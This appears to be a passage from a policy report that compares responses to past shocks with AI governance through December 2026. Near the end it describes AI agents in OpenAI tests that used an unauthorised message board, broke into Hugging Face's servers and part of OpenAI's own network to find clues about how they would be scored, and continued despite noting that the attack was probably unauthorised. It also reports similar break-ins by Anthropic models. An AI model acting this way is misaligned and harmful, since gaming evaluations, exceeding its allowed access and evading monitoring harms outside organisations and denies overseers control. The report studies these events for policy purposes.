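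Politicians can ignore such a majority if few people vote on the issue. Even after its rise, far fewer people chose AI as a priority than chose inflation (61 per cent). In a September poll of 1,502 registered voters, AI came last of 13 issues they said they cared about. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that the poll was conducted for a new group launched by Alex Bores, a politician whom the AI industry had opposed. The result is more credible because the group had no reason to make AI look unimportant.

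A rough calculation shows why salience matters. Take a district of 1,000 voters in which 660 want more regulation of AI and 120 want less, the proportions Navigator Research found nationally. Suppose that 2 per cent of the supporters and 25 per cent of the opponents would vote on this issue alone. Both percentages are invented, but opponents who work for or invest in AI companies might well care more. A politician who backs regulation would gain about 13 votes and lose 30. If the share of supporters who vote on the issue tripled to 6 per cent, the politician would gain about 40 votes and still lose 30, a net gain even though the number of people who want more regulation had not changed.

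Voters who care about an issue can reward a party for its position only if they think it is better on that issue than its opponents. Labow reports that 23 per cent of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither. A party has little to fear from doing nothing if it expects voters to think its opponents are just as bad. This could change if one party adopted a clear position, but AI regulation might then lose its support in the other party.

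Support for "more regulation" is too vague for a legislature to know what to pass. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people rated even the less popular kinds of proposal above the middle of the scale. A government could respond with a strict licensing law, a reporting requirement or a promise from the companies, and claim in each case that it had done what the public wanted. People also want things that conflict, so each side in Congress can quote the figure it prefers. In the Claims Journal report on the Quinnipiac poll, 81 per cent thought safety should come before innovation, while 69 per cent thought it important to stay ahead of China.

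In a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by The Straits Times, 73 per cent of respondents said developing AI safely and responsibly was more important than staying ahead of the rest of the world, and 23 per cent said the reverse. This suggests that most people would put safety first if they had to choose. But the question did not mention any downsides, such as lost jobs or a Chinese model that outperformed American ones, and opponents of a real bill would emphasize them.

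Public pressure may have more effect when people want to stop something than when they want a new rule. The Dutch government could respond to public opinion after Chernobyl by not building reactors. A town council can refuse permission for a data centre without writing safety standards or getting a bill through Congress. Opposition to data centres also rose more clearly than any other opinion about AI between the spring and summer of 2026, partly because people blamed data centres for higher electricity bills. But a town's refusal may only move a data centre elsewhere, and it would not stop AI agents from breaking into other companies' computers.

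## Evaluations of the rules that shocks produced

A town can refuse a data centre without making anyone safer, and a national law can fail in the same way. To judge a law, researchers have to compare the danger after it took effect with the danger that would have existed without it. They can't observe the second, so they estimate it by simulating a world without the law, extending an earlier trend, or comparing places that the law affected to different degrees. A full evaluation also includes what people did instead, since they may have avoided one danger by accepting another.

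### The atmosphere without the Montreal Protocol

Chemists understand ozone loss well enough to simulate a world in which nobody restricted CFCs. In 2009 the NASA scientist Paul Newman and colleagues did so, assuming that production of ozone-depleting chemicals kept growing by 3 per cent a year. Their simulated world lost 17 per cent of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67 per cent by 2065. By 2060, summer levels of the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn had more than doubled in northern mid-latitudes.

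The figure for 2065 is a better measure of the danger than of the treaty's effect because, as Schubert would point out, governments would have been unlikely to let two-thirds of the ozone layer disappear without acting. Estimates over a shorter period depend less on the assumption that governments would have done nothing. In 2015 Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues calculated that without the protocol, the Antarctic ozone hole would have been about 40 per cent larger by 2013.

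Measurements match the models. Steinbrecht (2026) describes ozone loss from the 1970s to the mid-1990s, followed by a slow recovery since about 2000. Ozone-depleting chemicals over Antarctica have fallen by about a third since their peak around 2000, relative to their level before the ozone hole appeared, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

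The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor test of the treaty, because it also depends on the weather. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports that the next year's hole reached 10.5 million square miles, the largest in a decade, because the winds that circle Antarctica were unusually strong. Newman estimated that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their peak.

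The latest full international assessment, from 2022, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica. American government scientists now expect the Antarctic ozone hole to recover by the 2070s. The next full assessment was due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). The treaty took effect less than four years after scientists discovered the hole, but the ozone layer took about fifteen years to start recovering and will need around eighty to recover fully over Antarctica.

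An exemption in the treaty may make this even longer. Governments did not restrict ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up in making other products, because they thought only about 0.5 per cent escaped. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) challenge this assumption in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*. According to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), they found that this use rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, that about 3.6 per cent now escapes, and that recovery in mid-latitudes could take seven years longer, with a range of six to eleven. The magazine gives the new recovery date as 2073, which is 33 years after 2040 rather than seven, so the study probably defines recovery differently from the official assessment.

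Scientists can detect some violations of the Montreal Protocol without entering a factory, which nobody could have done under the 1946 plans for international control of the atomic bomb. In 2018 one group reported that emissions of a banned CFC had been rising for several years, and in 2019 another traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell sharply.

The benefits appear to be far larger than the costs. A 1997 study for the Canadian government put the benefits to fisheries, farming and materials alone at about twice the cost of the controls. In 2020 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would prevent about 2.3 million deaths from skin cancer among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. That estimate is based on a comparison with a simulated world without the treaty, where people might have learned to stay out of the sun.

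### Reactor performance under INPO

American reactors became much more reliable after electricity companies founded INPO to inspect one another's plants. In 1980 a typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by the early 1990s it had about one. Such a shutdown usually means that something has gone wrong, though not that there has been an accident. Reactors produced less than 60 per cent of their maximum output in 1980 and about 90 per cent by the early 2000s.

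It is hard to say how much of this improvement INPO caused. Every American company with a working reactor joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience. Changes in the electricity market explain some of the later gains. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) cites one study that found deregulation in the late 1990s made nuclear plants more efficient, and another that found no detectable decline in safety.

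The history of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania suggests that INPO needed the support of a regulator. INPO criticised the plant for years with little result. In March 1987 the NRC shut it down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's directors that their managers were an embarrassment to the industry, and several senior executives left. Inspectors could also miss serious problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, where a valve had stuck open in 1977, found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught the damage in time.

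The chemical industry offers a better test of voluntary programmes. After a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, American chemical companies adopted a set of safety and environmental principles called Responsible Care. Many companies did not join, so in 2000 Andrew King and Michael Lenox could compare members with non-members. They found that members had reduced their pollution more slowly. At that time the programme had no independent inspections and did not expel companies that ignored its principles, so joining may have been an easy way to look responsible.

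### Did the 1962 drug law keep out useful medicines?

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the drug law passed after thalidomide had done more harm than good. He used data from before 1962 to relate the number of new drugs to the size of the market, and predicted that companies would have introduced about forty new drugs a year without the law. They introduced an average of about sixteen a year from 1963 to 1970.

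A law that requires proof that drugs work should reduce the number of new ones, since some don't. But Peltzman thought that few of the drugs introduced before the law had been useless, because doctors and hospitals soon stopped buying those that were. If so, the law had mostly blocked good drugs. He estimated that the net loss to patients was equivalent to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on prescriptions.

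Critics replied that the number of new drugs had already been falling for about three years before the law. The 1950s may have been an exceptional decade, after which a decline was likely anyway. Peltzman also weighted a slight variation on an existing drug the same as a cure for a fatal disease. FDA officials argued that the number of important new drugs had hardly changed.

Later evidence also cast doubt on his claim that the market had removed ineffective drugs. The 1962 law required a review of drugs introduced since 1938. By 1984 officials had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. But many of these products were combinations or copies of older drugs, so the share does not show how many genuinely new drugs were ineffective.

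Comparing the United States with Britain avoids the need to extend a trend. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research had fallen about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s, but only about threefold in Britain. If the British decline shows what would have happened without the law, the law roughly doubled the cost of developing a drug in the United States. This may understate the effect of regulation, because Britain introduced its own, milder controls after thalidomide, or overstate it, if American companies moved their most promising research to Britain.

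The law probably did reduce the number of new drugs, though by less than Peltzman claimed. It is much harder to tell whether it caused more deaths than it prevented. A single disaster on the scale of thalidomide would have outweighed years of smaller benefits, and nobody knows how many such disasters the law prevented. Politics may also make regulators too cautious, because the victims of a harmful drug can testify before Congress, while people who die waiting for a useful one rarely know that it could have saved them.

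### Coal power and winter deaths after Fukushima

Within days of the Fukushima accident, the German government ordered eight of the country's seventeen reactors to shut down. Germany closed the last three in April 2023. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) estimates the cost of the earlier closures using a machine-learning model trained on hourly data from power plants. The model predicted how much electricity each plant would have produced if the reactors had stayed open.

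Jarvis and colleagues found that coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power, at a cost to society of €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Most of this cost came from deaths caused by air pollution. In a 2019 draft, they had put the cost at about $12 billion a year. The Marginal Revolution blog post *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) quotes the draft's figure of 1,100 extra deaths a year. The drop between the two versions shows how much such results depend on the modelling, but the published estimate is still large.

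Jarvis and colleagues conclude that officials would have had to considerably overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the closures were worthwhile. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose a major accident in Germany would cost €500 billion, an invented figure. To justify their cost of €3 billion a year, the closures would have to prevent one accident every 167 years. By 2011, two accidents of the highest severity had occurred worldwide in about 14,000 reactor-years, which implies one about every 700 years for ten reactors. At that rate, an accident would have to cost about €2.1 trillion for the closures to be worth it.

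The rate for German reactors could differ from the world average, and two accidents are too few to estimate it well. It is also unclear how much of the cost to attribute to Fukushima, because Germany had already passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power by the early 2020s. The government extended the reactors' lives in late 2010 but reversed this a few months later, after the accident. The main change from the 2002 law was that eight reactors closed earlier. The disaster revived an existing proposal, as Kingdon would expect.

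Japan had stopped all its reactors by September 2013, and none restarted until August 2015. Power companies burned more imported fuel, so electricity prices rose, especially in regions that had relied heavily on nuclear power. In *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021) found that the higher prices led people to use less energy and caused more deaths in very cold weather.

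An earlier draft estimated about 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities, which had 28 per cent of Japan's population. If the rest of the country responded in the same way, the total would be about 4,600. The Cato Institute's *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* compares the deaths from higher prices with an estimated 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and 130 projected deaths from radiation. It concludes that stopping the reactors probably killed more people than the accident.

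That conclusion depends on applying results from large cities to the whole country. Officials in Fukushima prefecture later attributed more than 2,300 deaths to the hardships of evacuation and displacement, which narrows the gap. Most of these deaths, too, resulted from the response rather than from radiation. Neidell and colleagues wrote in their 2019 abstract that higher prices caused more deaths than the accident, but they left this out of the published abstract.

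Prices may also not explain all of the change in energy use. The Japanese government urged people to save electricity, and asked for larger cuts in regions with larger shortages. Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka found that these campaigns increased deaths, particularly on very hot days, because people used less air conditioning. Some of the effect that Neidell and colleagues attribute to prices could therefore come from the campaigns. In either case, people died because they used less electricity. The government could have avoided some of these deaths by protecting old people from the cuts, without restarting any reactors.

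### The reactors that countries did not build after Chernobyl

The fear that followed Chernobyl may have done even more harm. Makarin and colleagues found that the growth of nuclear power worldwide fell immediately and permanently after the 1986 accident, mainly in democracies. They estimate that the resulting air pollution caused the loss of 318 million years of life globally, including 141 million in the United States and 33 million in Britain. They warn against taking the global figure literally, because they could not fully assess the benefit of a lower risk of meltdowns.

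They also found that opponents of nuclear power had used the Chernobyl accident against it. Fossil fuel companies gave more money to congressional candidates after the accident, and the politicians who received it voted against nuclear power more often. American newspapers with more fossil fuel advertising began printing more articles against nuclear power. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by miners' unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear power, but no more likely to speak about other public safety issues.

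The response may have made the remaining reactors more dangerous. Countries that built few new reactors kept old ones running beyond their planned retirement, and Makarin and colleagues found that such reactors were more likely to have accidents. A government that stops building reactors but keeps its old ones running can lose the benefits of nuclear power without removing much of the risk.

Chernobyl can't explain the whole decline. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* treats the accident as only one of several causes. US companies ordered reactors between 1975 and 1978, before Three Mile Island, and later cancelled all of them. Reactors take many years to build, so earlier orders kept the number of working plants rising into the 1980s. Growth would have slowed when those orders ran out, even without Chernobyl. The difference between democracies and other countries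 could also exist because most early adopters of nuclear power were rich democracies whose demand for electricity was growing more slowly.

After the Chernobyl accident, engineers upgraded all reactors of the same type to correct the design faults that had caused it. The upgrades got far less public attention than the decisions to abandon new plants, and the reactors kept producing electricity.

### Road deaths after September 11

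After a shock, people can put themselves in danger even without a new rule. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, although driving the same distance is much more dangerous. In 2006 the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer compared road deaths in the following year with the average for the same months in the five years before 2001. He estimated that about 1,500 people had died because they avoided flying, roughly half as many as died in the attacks.

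In 2009 Jenny Su and colleagues found no clear national increase in road deaths, but did find one in the Northeast, nearest the attacks. Citations for driving under the influence of alcohol or drugs also rose there, so stress may explain the deaths better than a fear of flying. Comparing road deaths with earlier years can't separate these explanations, and an ordinary change in traffic or weather can look like an effect of the attacks.

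In 2007, Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon studied the effect of the new security rules. Airports had started screening all checked bags on different dates, so the researchers could compare airports before and after the change. They found that screening reduced the number of passengers by about 6 per cent. By their estimate, the resulting switch to driving killed about 129 people in the last three months of 2002. Nobody knows how many bombings baggage screening prevented, so this does not show that it was a mistake, but its designers could have taken the extra driving into account.

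### Bank rules from the 2008 crisis to Silicon Valley Bank

After the 2008 financial crisis, the United States adopted new bank rules, but Congress weakened them before it could be clear how well they worked. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, and in July 2010 President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act, which required stricter supervision of bank groups with at least $50 billion in assets. These groups had to take regular stress tests, which estimate how much a bank would lose in a severe recession, and to manage the risk that depositors would withdraw their money at once.

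Large banks became better able to absorb losses. Their best-quality capital, mostly money from shareholders, rose from 5.5 per cent of their risk-weighted assets in early 2009 to 12.5 per cent at the end of 2016. New international standards and pressure from investors contributed to this rise along with the Act. But Natasha Sarin and Lawrence Summers found in 2016 that share prices and other market measures gave little sign that large banks had become safer. They suggested that the banks' businesses had become less valuable, which would leave shareholders with a smaller cushion than the official ratios implied.

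Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) was one of the banks that wanted weaker rules. In 2015 its chief executive, Greg Becker, asked Congress to raise the $50 billion threshold for stricter rules and said that his bank did not present the risks the law was designed to control. In May 2018, almost ten years after Lehman failed, Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion with votes from both parties. The Federal Reserve, which supervises large banking groups, could still apply stricter rules to groups above $100 billion, but in 2019 it relaxed many of those rules.

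Silicon Valley Bank grew from about $57 billion in assets at the end of 2018 to more than $200 billion at the end of 2021. It put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Most of its deposits were above the limit for government insurance. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion, and the next morning they tried to withdraw another $100 billion. Regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

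In April 2023, the Federal Reserve published a review led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. It blamed SVB's managers first, for failing to control obvious risks. It also found that supervisors were slow to recognise these risks and then did not force the bank to correct them. The review concluded that the relaxation of rules in 2018 and 2019 had contributed to the failure by lowering requirements and making supervisors less assertive. Under the earlier rules, SVB would have had to hold more cash and easily sold assets, and would have faced stress tests sooner. According to the review, this might not have saved the bank but would probably have made it stronger.

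The central bank's inspector general reached a similar conclusion about the managers and supervisors in September 2023. Randal Quarles, who had led the 2019 changes, denied that the changes were to blame. He had an interest in defending them, and Barr, who wanted to reverse them, had an interest in criticising them. The evidence that supervisors saw problems and did not act is stronger than the evidence that the old rules would have prevented the failure.

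The rules in place before 2018 might well have failed too. SVB lost or was about to lose about 85 per cent of its deposits in two days, far more than those rules would have prepared it for. The official stress tests of the time also concentrated on recessions with falling interest rates, while SVB was vulnerable to rising ones. Two other banks that failed that spring, Signature and First Republic, had no holding company, so most of the stricter rules would not have applied to them even before 2018. The relaxation is best seen as one cause of SVB's weakness.

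SVB's failure was a new shock, but it did not quickly restore the old rules. In July 2023 regulators proposed higher capital requirements, including for banks with more than $100 billion in assets. Banks campaigned against the proposal, and by September 2024 Barr had announced plans to weaken it.

### What separated the successes from the failures

The most successful rules addressed the cause of the danger and left people with a safe alternative. Companies could replace CFCs with other chemicals, and engineers could repair Chernobyl-type reactors without shutting them down. Closing German reactors also removed a danger, but coal replaced them. But some of the chemicals that replaced CFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so governments amended the Montreal Protocol in 2016 to reduce their use.

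| Response | What people used instead | Who could see it failing | Who gained from a strong rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Substitute chemicals | Scientists in any country, from air samples | Makers of substitutes |
| INPO | Nothing, since the reactors kept running | Inspectors from other companies | Owners of well-run reactors |
| 1962 drug law | Older drugs | Almost nobody, if a useful drug was never developed | Patients, and companies with approved drugs |
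| German reactor closures | Coal and imported electricity | Researchers, because pollution deaths look like other deaths | Opponents of nuclear power and rival energy companies |
| US bank rules after 2008 | Lenders outside the rules | Supervisors with confidential information | Taxpayers and depositors |

The last column helps explain which rules lasted. Companies that had invested in substitutes wanted every country to give up CFCs, and the owners of good reactors did not want a careless competitor to ruin the industry. Taxpayers benefit from strict bank rules, but few follow the details, while each bank knows how much a rule costs it. Powerful interest groups can also preserve a harmful response, as fossil fuel companies may have done after Chernobyl.

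Wiener and Collingridge both favour rules that governments can revise, and the Montreal Protocol supports their view. But Congress revised the bank rules too, and SVB became less resilient as a result. The treaty's members met regularly, with new measurements of the atmosphere, and a growing number of companies had substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals to sell. Congress reopened the bank rules after a long period without a major bank failure, when banks were asking for relief and few voters were paying attention.

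## Responses to AI shocks from 2022 to 2026

Investigators could judge the weaker bank rules because a bank failed under them. Most AI rules are too new to judge this way, and by early December 2026 Congress had not agreed on the main American ones. For now, the most useful way to assess each response to AI is to record its date and check whether it is legally binding on companies.

Most responses followed one of two shocks. On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which let anyone with a web browser see what the new AI models could do. In July 2026, AI agents, models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, broke into Hugging Face's systems. The table sorts the main responses by kind. Several concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

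| Kind | Date | Response | Position on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | March and May 2023 | Open letters on a pause and on human extinction | No legal force |
| Statement | November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | No legal force |
| Statement | September 2026 | US–China channel for AI incidents | An agreement to talk |
| Voluntary commitment | July 2023 | Safety promises by seven AI companies | No penalty for breach |
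| Voluntary commitment | August and September 2026 | Pauses in training at OpenAI | The company decides when to resume |
| Voluntary commitment | September 2026 | White House accord with six companies | First milestones due on 31 December |
| Bill | July 2026 | AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee |
| Bill | July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | In a House committee, with one sponsor rewriting it |
| Bill | September 2026 | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced in both chambers |
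| Binding rule | October 2023 | US executive order on AI | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Binding rule | May 2024 | EU duties for general-purpose models | In force since August 2025 |
| Binding rule | September 2025 | California's frontier AI law | In force since January 2026 |
| Binding rule | December 2025 | New York's frontier AI law | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Binding rule | Before July 2026 | Illinois's audit law | Signed |

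### ChatGPT and the first round of rules

ChatGPT's release alarmed many people who understood the technology, although it was not a disaster. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. No leading laboratory announced such a pause. Biologists had complied with a similar request in 1974, but by March 2023 several companies were already racing to sell AI products.

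In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of researchers in signing a one-sentence statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. In November, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. They recognised that AI could cause catastrophic harm and promised to cooperate, but did not agree to any limits on AI development.

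The first binding American response was an executive order that President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT's release. It required companies training the largest models to tell the government about them and share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The order is a counterexample to Higgs's ratchet, since the powers it created lasted less than fifteen months. Presidents can issue and revoke executive orders quickly because neither step needs a vote in Congress.

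Downs's prediction that agencies outlast the public's enthusiasm was more accurate. The Biden administration also created an AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration kept but renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* describes how the center began making voluntary agreements with developers to test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. The center had lost the order's legal backing, but it still had staff who knew how to test a model when officials became worried again.

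The European Union acted more slowly and produced a rule that is harder to undo. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT. It set stricter duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, but no special rules for general-purpose models. National governments were already discussing such rules and added some in a joint position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release and too soon for ChatGPT to have been the cause. But the European Parliament went much further in June 2023, and the final law requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. As with the elixir deaths of 1937, a bill already existed and the shock probably changed its contents.

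The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, thirty-two months after ChatGPT's release. The European Commission could not fine companies for breaking them until August 2026.

American states also acted without waiting for a disaster. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later Newsom signed a milder law, also by Wiener, that requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York adopted a similar law in December 2025.

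Meanwhile, Trump issued an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws and to consider withholding money from states that had them (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Some Republicans objected too, including Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, who argued that a president can't block state laws by executive order. By May 2026, several important parts of the plan had stalled, according to National Law Review.

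The administration had begun to worry about AI and cyberattacks before the attack on Hugging Face. In early May, after Anthropic previewed a model called Mythos that raised fears about how quickly attackers could exploit software flaws, officials considered requiring companies to get government clearance before releasing certain frontier models. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, compared this to the FDA's review of drugs. Two members of Congress later said that the Commerce Department had used export controls to restrict access to two of Anthropic's models, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*. If so, the government could already restrict some models under laws passed for other purposes.

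### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into computers. It used fewer safeguards than in its public products because it wanted to measure what the models could do. The agents in the test should have had no contact with the internet or with one another.

Some of the agents' tasks were impossible, and the agents working on these looked for ways to cheat. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find clues about how OpenAI would score the test. From 11 July they ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. *The Hugging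 Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the data of OpenAI's customers was not affected.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring triggered an alert only on 19 July, by which time agents had also gained control of part of OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

OpenAI could have stopped the agents much earlier. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 5 July, after agents had caused an outage, the security team opened an investigation. Staff blocked one of the routes the agents had used, rebuilt the affected system and resumed the tests. The leaders of that investigation did not know about the message board, an example of what Barkett and colleagues call structural secrecy. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks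 before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) also reports that OpenAI failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their tests.

Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests the company had set up incorrectly. By the end of September, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), companies had reported several incidents in which their models hacked outside systems, including government websites. Repeated incidents at two leading companies suggest a danger that goes beyond one company's carelessness.

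### Who investigated

OpenAI ran its own investigation of the attack under a safety committee of its board, with help from the security company CrowdStrike. It also gave access to three outside researchers: two from METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group.

The outside investigation was useful but narrow. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on the week from 7 to 13 July. They did not examine earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own network or the company's plans to prevent another attack. OpenAI did not pay them, and it gave them more than a thousand unedited records of what agents had done. It could remove any non-public information from their report, but the researchers stated that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

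The commission that investigated Three Mile Island, by contrast, could criticise the regulator as well as the company. METR has since asked for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run the models, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data. OpenAI has no legal duty to give investigators this access if there is another attack.

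Nobody disputes that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the attack is much easier to attribute than COVID-19 was. People disagree about what it revealed. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" because the agents took dangerous actions that no human had directed. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason magazine that the system had done what people told it to do and had found security flaws along the way. In his view, the attack looks more like an ordinary security failure than a sign that people are losing control of AI.

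The records better support OpenAI's description. The company had told its agents to break into test programs, not into another business, and some agents wrote in their working notes that the attack was probably unauthorised, then continued. But Thierer is right that the agents were in a test that rewarded hacking. The incident does not show how often agents doing office work would behave this way.

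### What the companies did

OpenAI responded fastest. It isolated the model responsible for most of the attack, delayed training runs and spent more on monitoring agents. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its training, and in late September it paused training of its most capable models after further incidents. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. The open letter of 2023 had called for a pause in training, but companies did not pause then.

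These pauses are easier to explain than a six-month halt would have been, because a company has a reason to stop agents that might attack its own network even if it doesn't care about the public. OpenAI also attributed its new safeguards partly to the abilities of its forthcoming model, Astra, so it might have adopted some of them without the attack.

OpenAI was still in a hurry to release products. A week after it accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face hack, its chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington to argue for the speedy release of its latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that by late August OpenAI had slowed its work on frontier models and was helping to organise an open letter about AI risks. OpenAI began releasing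 Astra in early September. It may have been sincere both in urging speed and in slowing down, but nobody outside the company could decide whether the safeguards were good enough to proceed.

### The kill switch bill

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Democratic congressman Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require companies to keep the ability to slow down or stop their most powerful AI systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company, rather than an official, would carry out the order, which would have to be proportionate to the danger. A company might first have to disable one ability or limit access, and later shut the model down.

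The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earn at least $500 million a year. An emergency order could follow if a system sabotaged an instruction to shut down, hid its actions from monitors or pursued a goal its developer never intended. It could also follow if unintended behaviour caused ten deaths or $100 million in damage. A company that defied the order could face fines of $20 million a day.

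As drafted, though, the bill would not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during "structured testing" and covers only systems that companies offer to others. The attack began in a test, and OpenAI had not released the model that did most of the damage. The bill's sponsors could fix this with a few words but had not done so four months later.

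A kill switch would also have been redundant, because OpenAI could already stop the tests. It began doing so on 19 July, the day its monitoring raised the alarm, but for the previous eight days it had not known that it needed to. A rule that addressed the cause of this attack would have covered monitoring and how companies isolate dangerous tests. The power to order a shutdown would matter more if a company knew about a danger but kept a profitable system running.

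Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) describes Thierer's other objections. He thinks the government probably couldn't use such a power in time, and that companies might do only what the law required instead of competing to be safer. The second objection is weaker than it sounds. Companies were already competing in July, but none of them could show customers how well it supervised agents inside its own laboratories, so customers couldn't tell which company was safer.

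### The proposal that was already waiting

Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman with a degree in artificial intelligence, had a broader proposal ready before the attack. On 4 June he and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), it would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans, assess the risks of each new model before release and let licensed auditors inspect them every six months. Companies that broke the rules could have faced fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. The draft would also have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation a basis in law and $300 million over three years.

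In return, the draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models, though states could still have regulated how people use them. The companies would have gained a single national rule, while supporters of strict state laws would have had to trust Congress to enforce and renew it.

The full draft might have needed approval from eight House committees, so its sponsors split it into eleven bills. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the House Science Committee approved its share of the bills in July, but that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow". The FRONTIER Act, which contains the main safety provisions, went to another committee after the sponsors introduced it on 23 July, the same day as the kill switch bill.

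Kingdon's model fits these events well. The attack gave Obernolte and Trahan a problem to point to, and their proposal was seven weeks old when they introduced it as a bill. But the bill did not become law, because its supporters still disagreed about how far it should override state laws. In November Trahan outlined a new version that would replace only state laws weaker than the federal one. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte had not accepted her changes and that she might continue without him. Her version would also require companies to disclose when AI systems are helping to build new models with little human involvement.

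### Senate hearings and the White House accord

The Senate concentrated on who should be liable when an AI agent breaks into a computer system. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chaired a hearing on rogue agents on 30 September and announced a bill that would make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Paul Ohm, a law professor, told senators that hacking laws often require proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent does the hacking. He wanted developers to be liable even if nobody could prove they had been careless.

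Unlike the kill switch bill, liability gives companies a reason to prevent harm before officials notice it. But a court case can take years, and a company can't pay for a catastrophe if the damage exceeds its assets. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing group Apollo Research, instead recommended that evaluators work inside companies while the companies develop and use models. This might have exposed the unauthorised message board.

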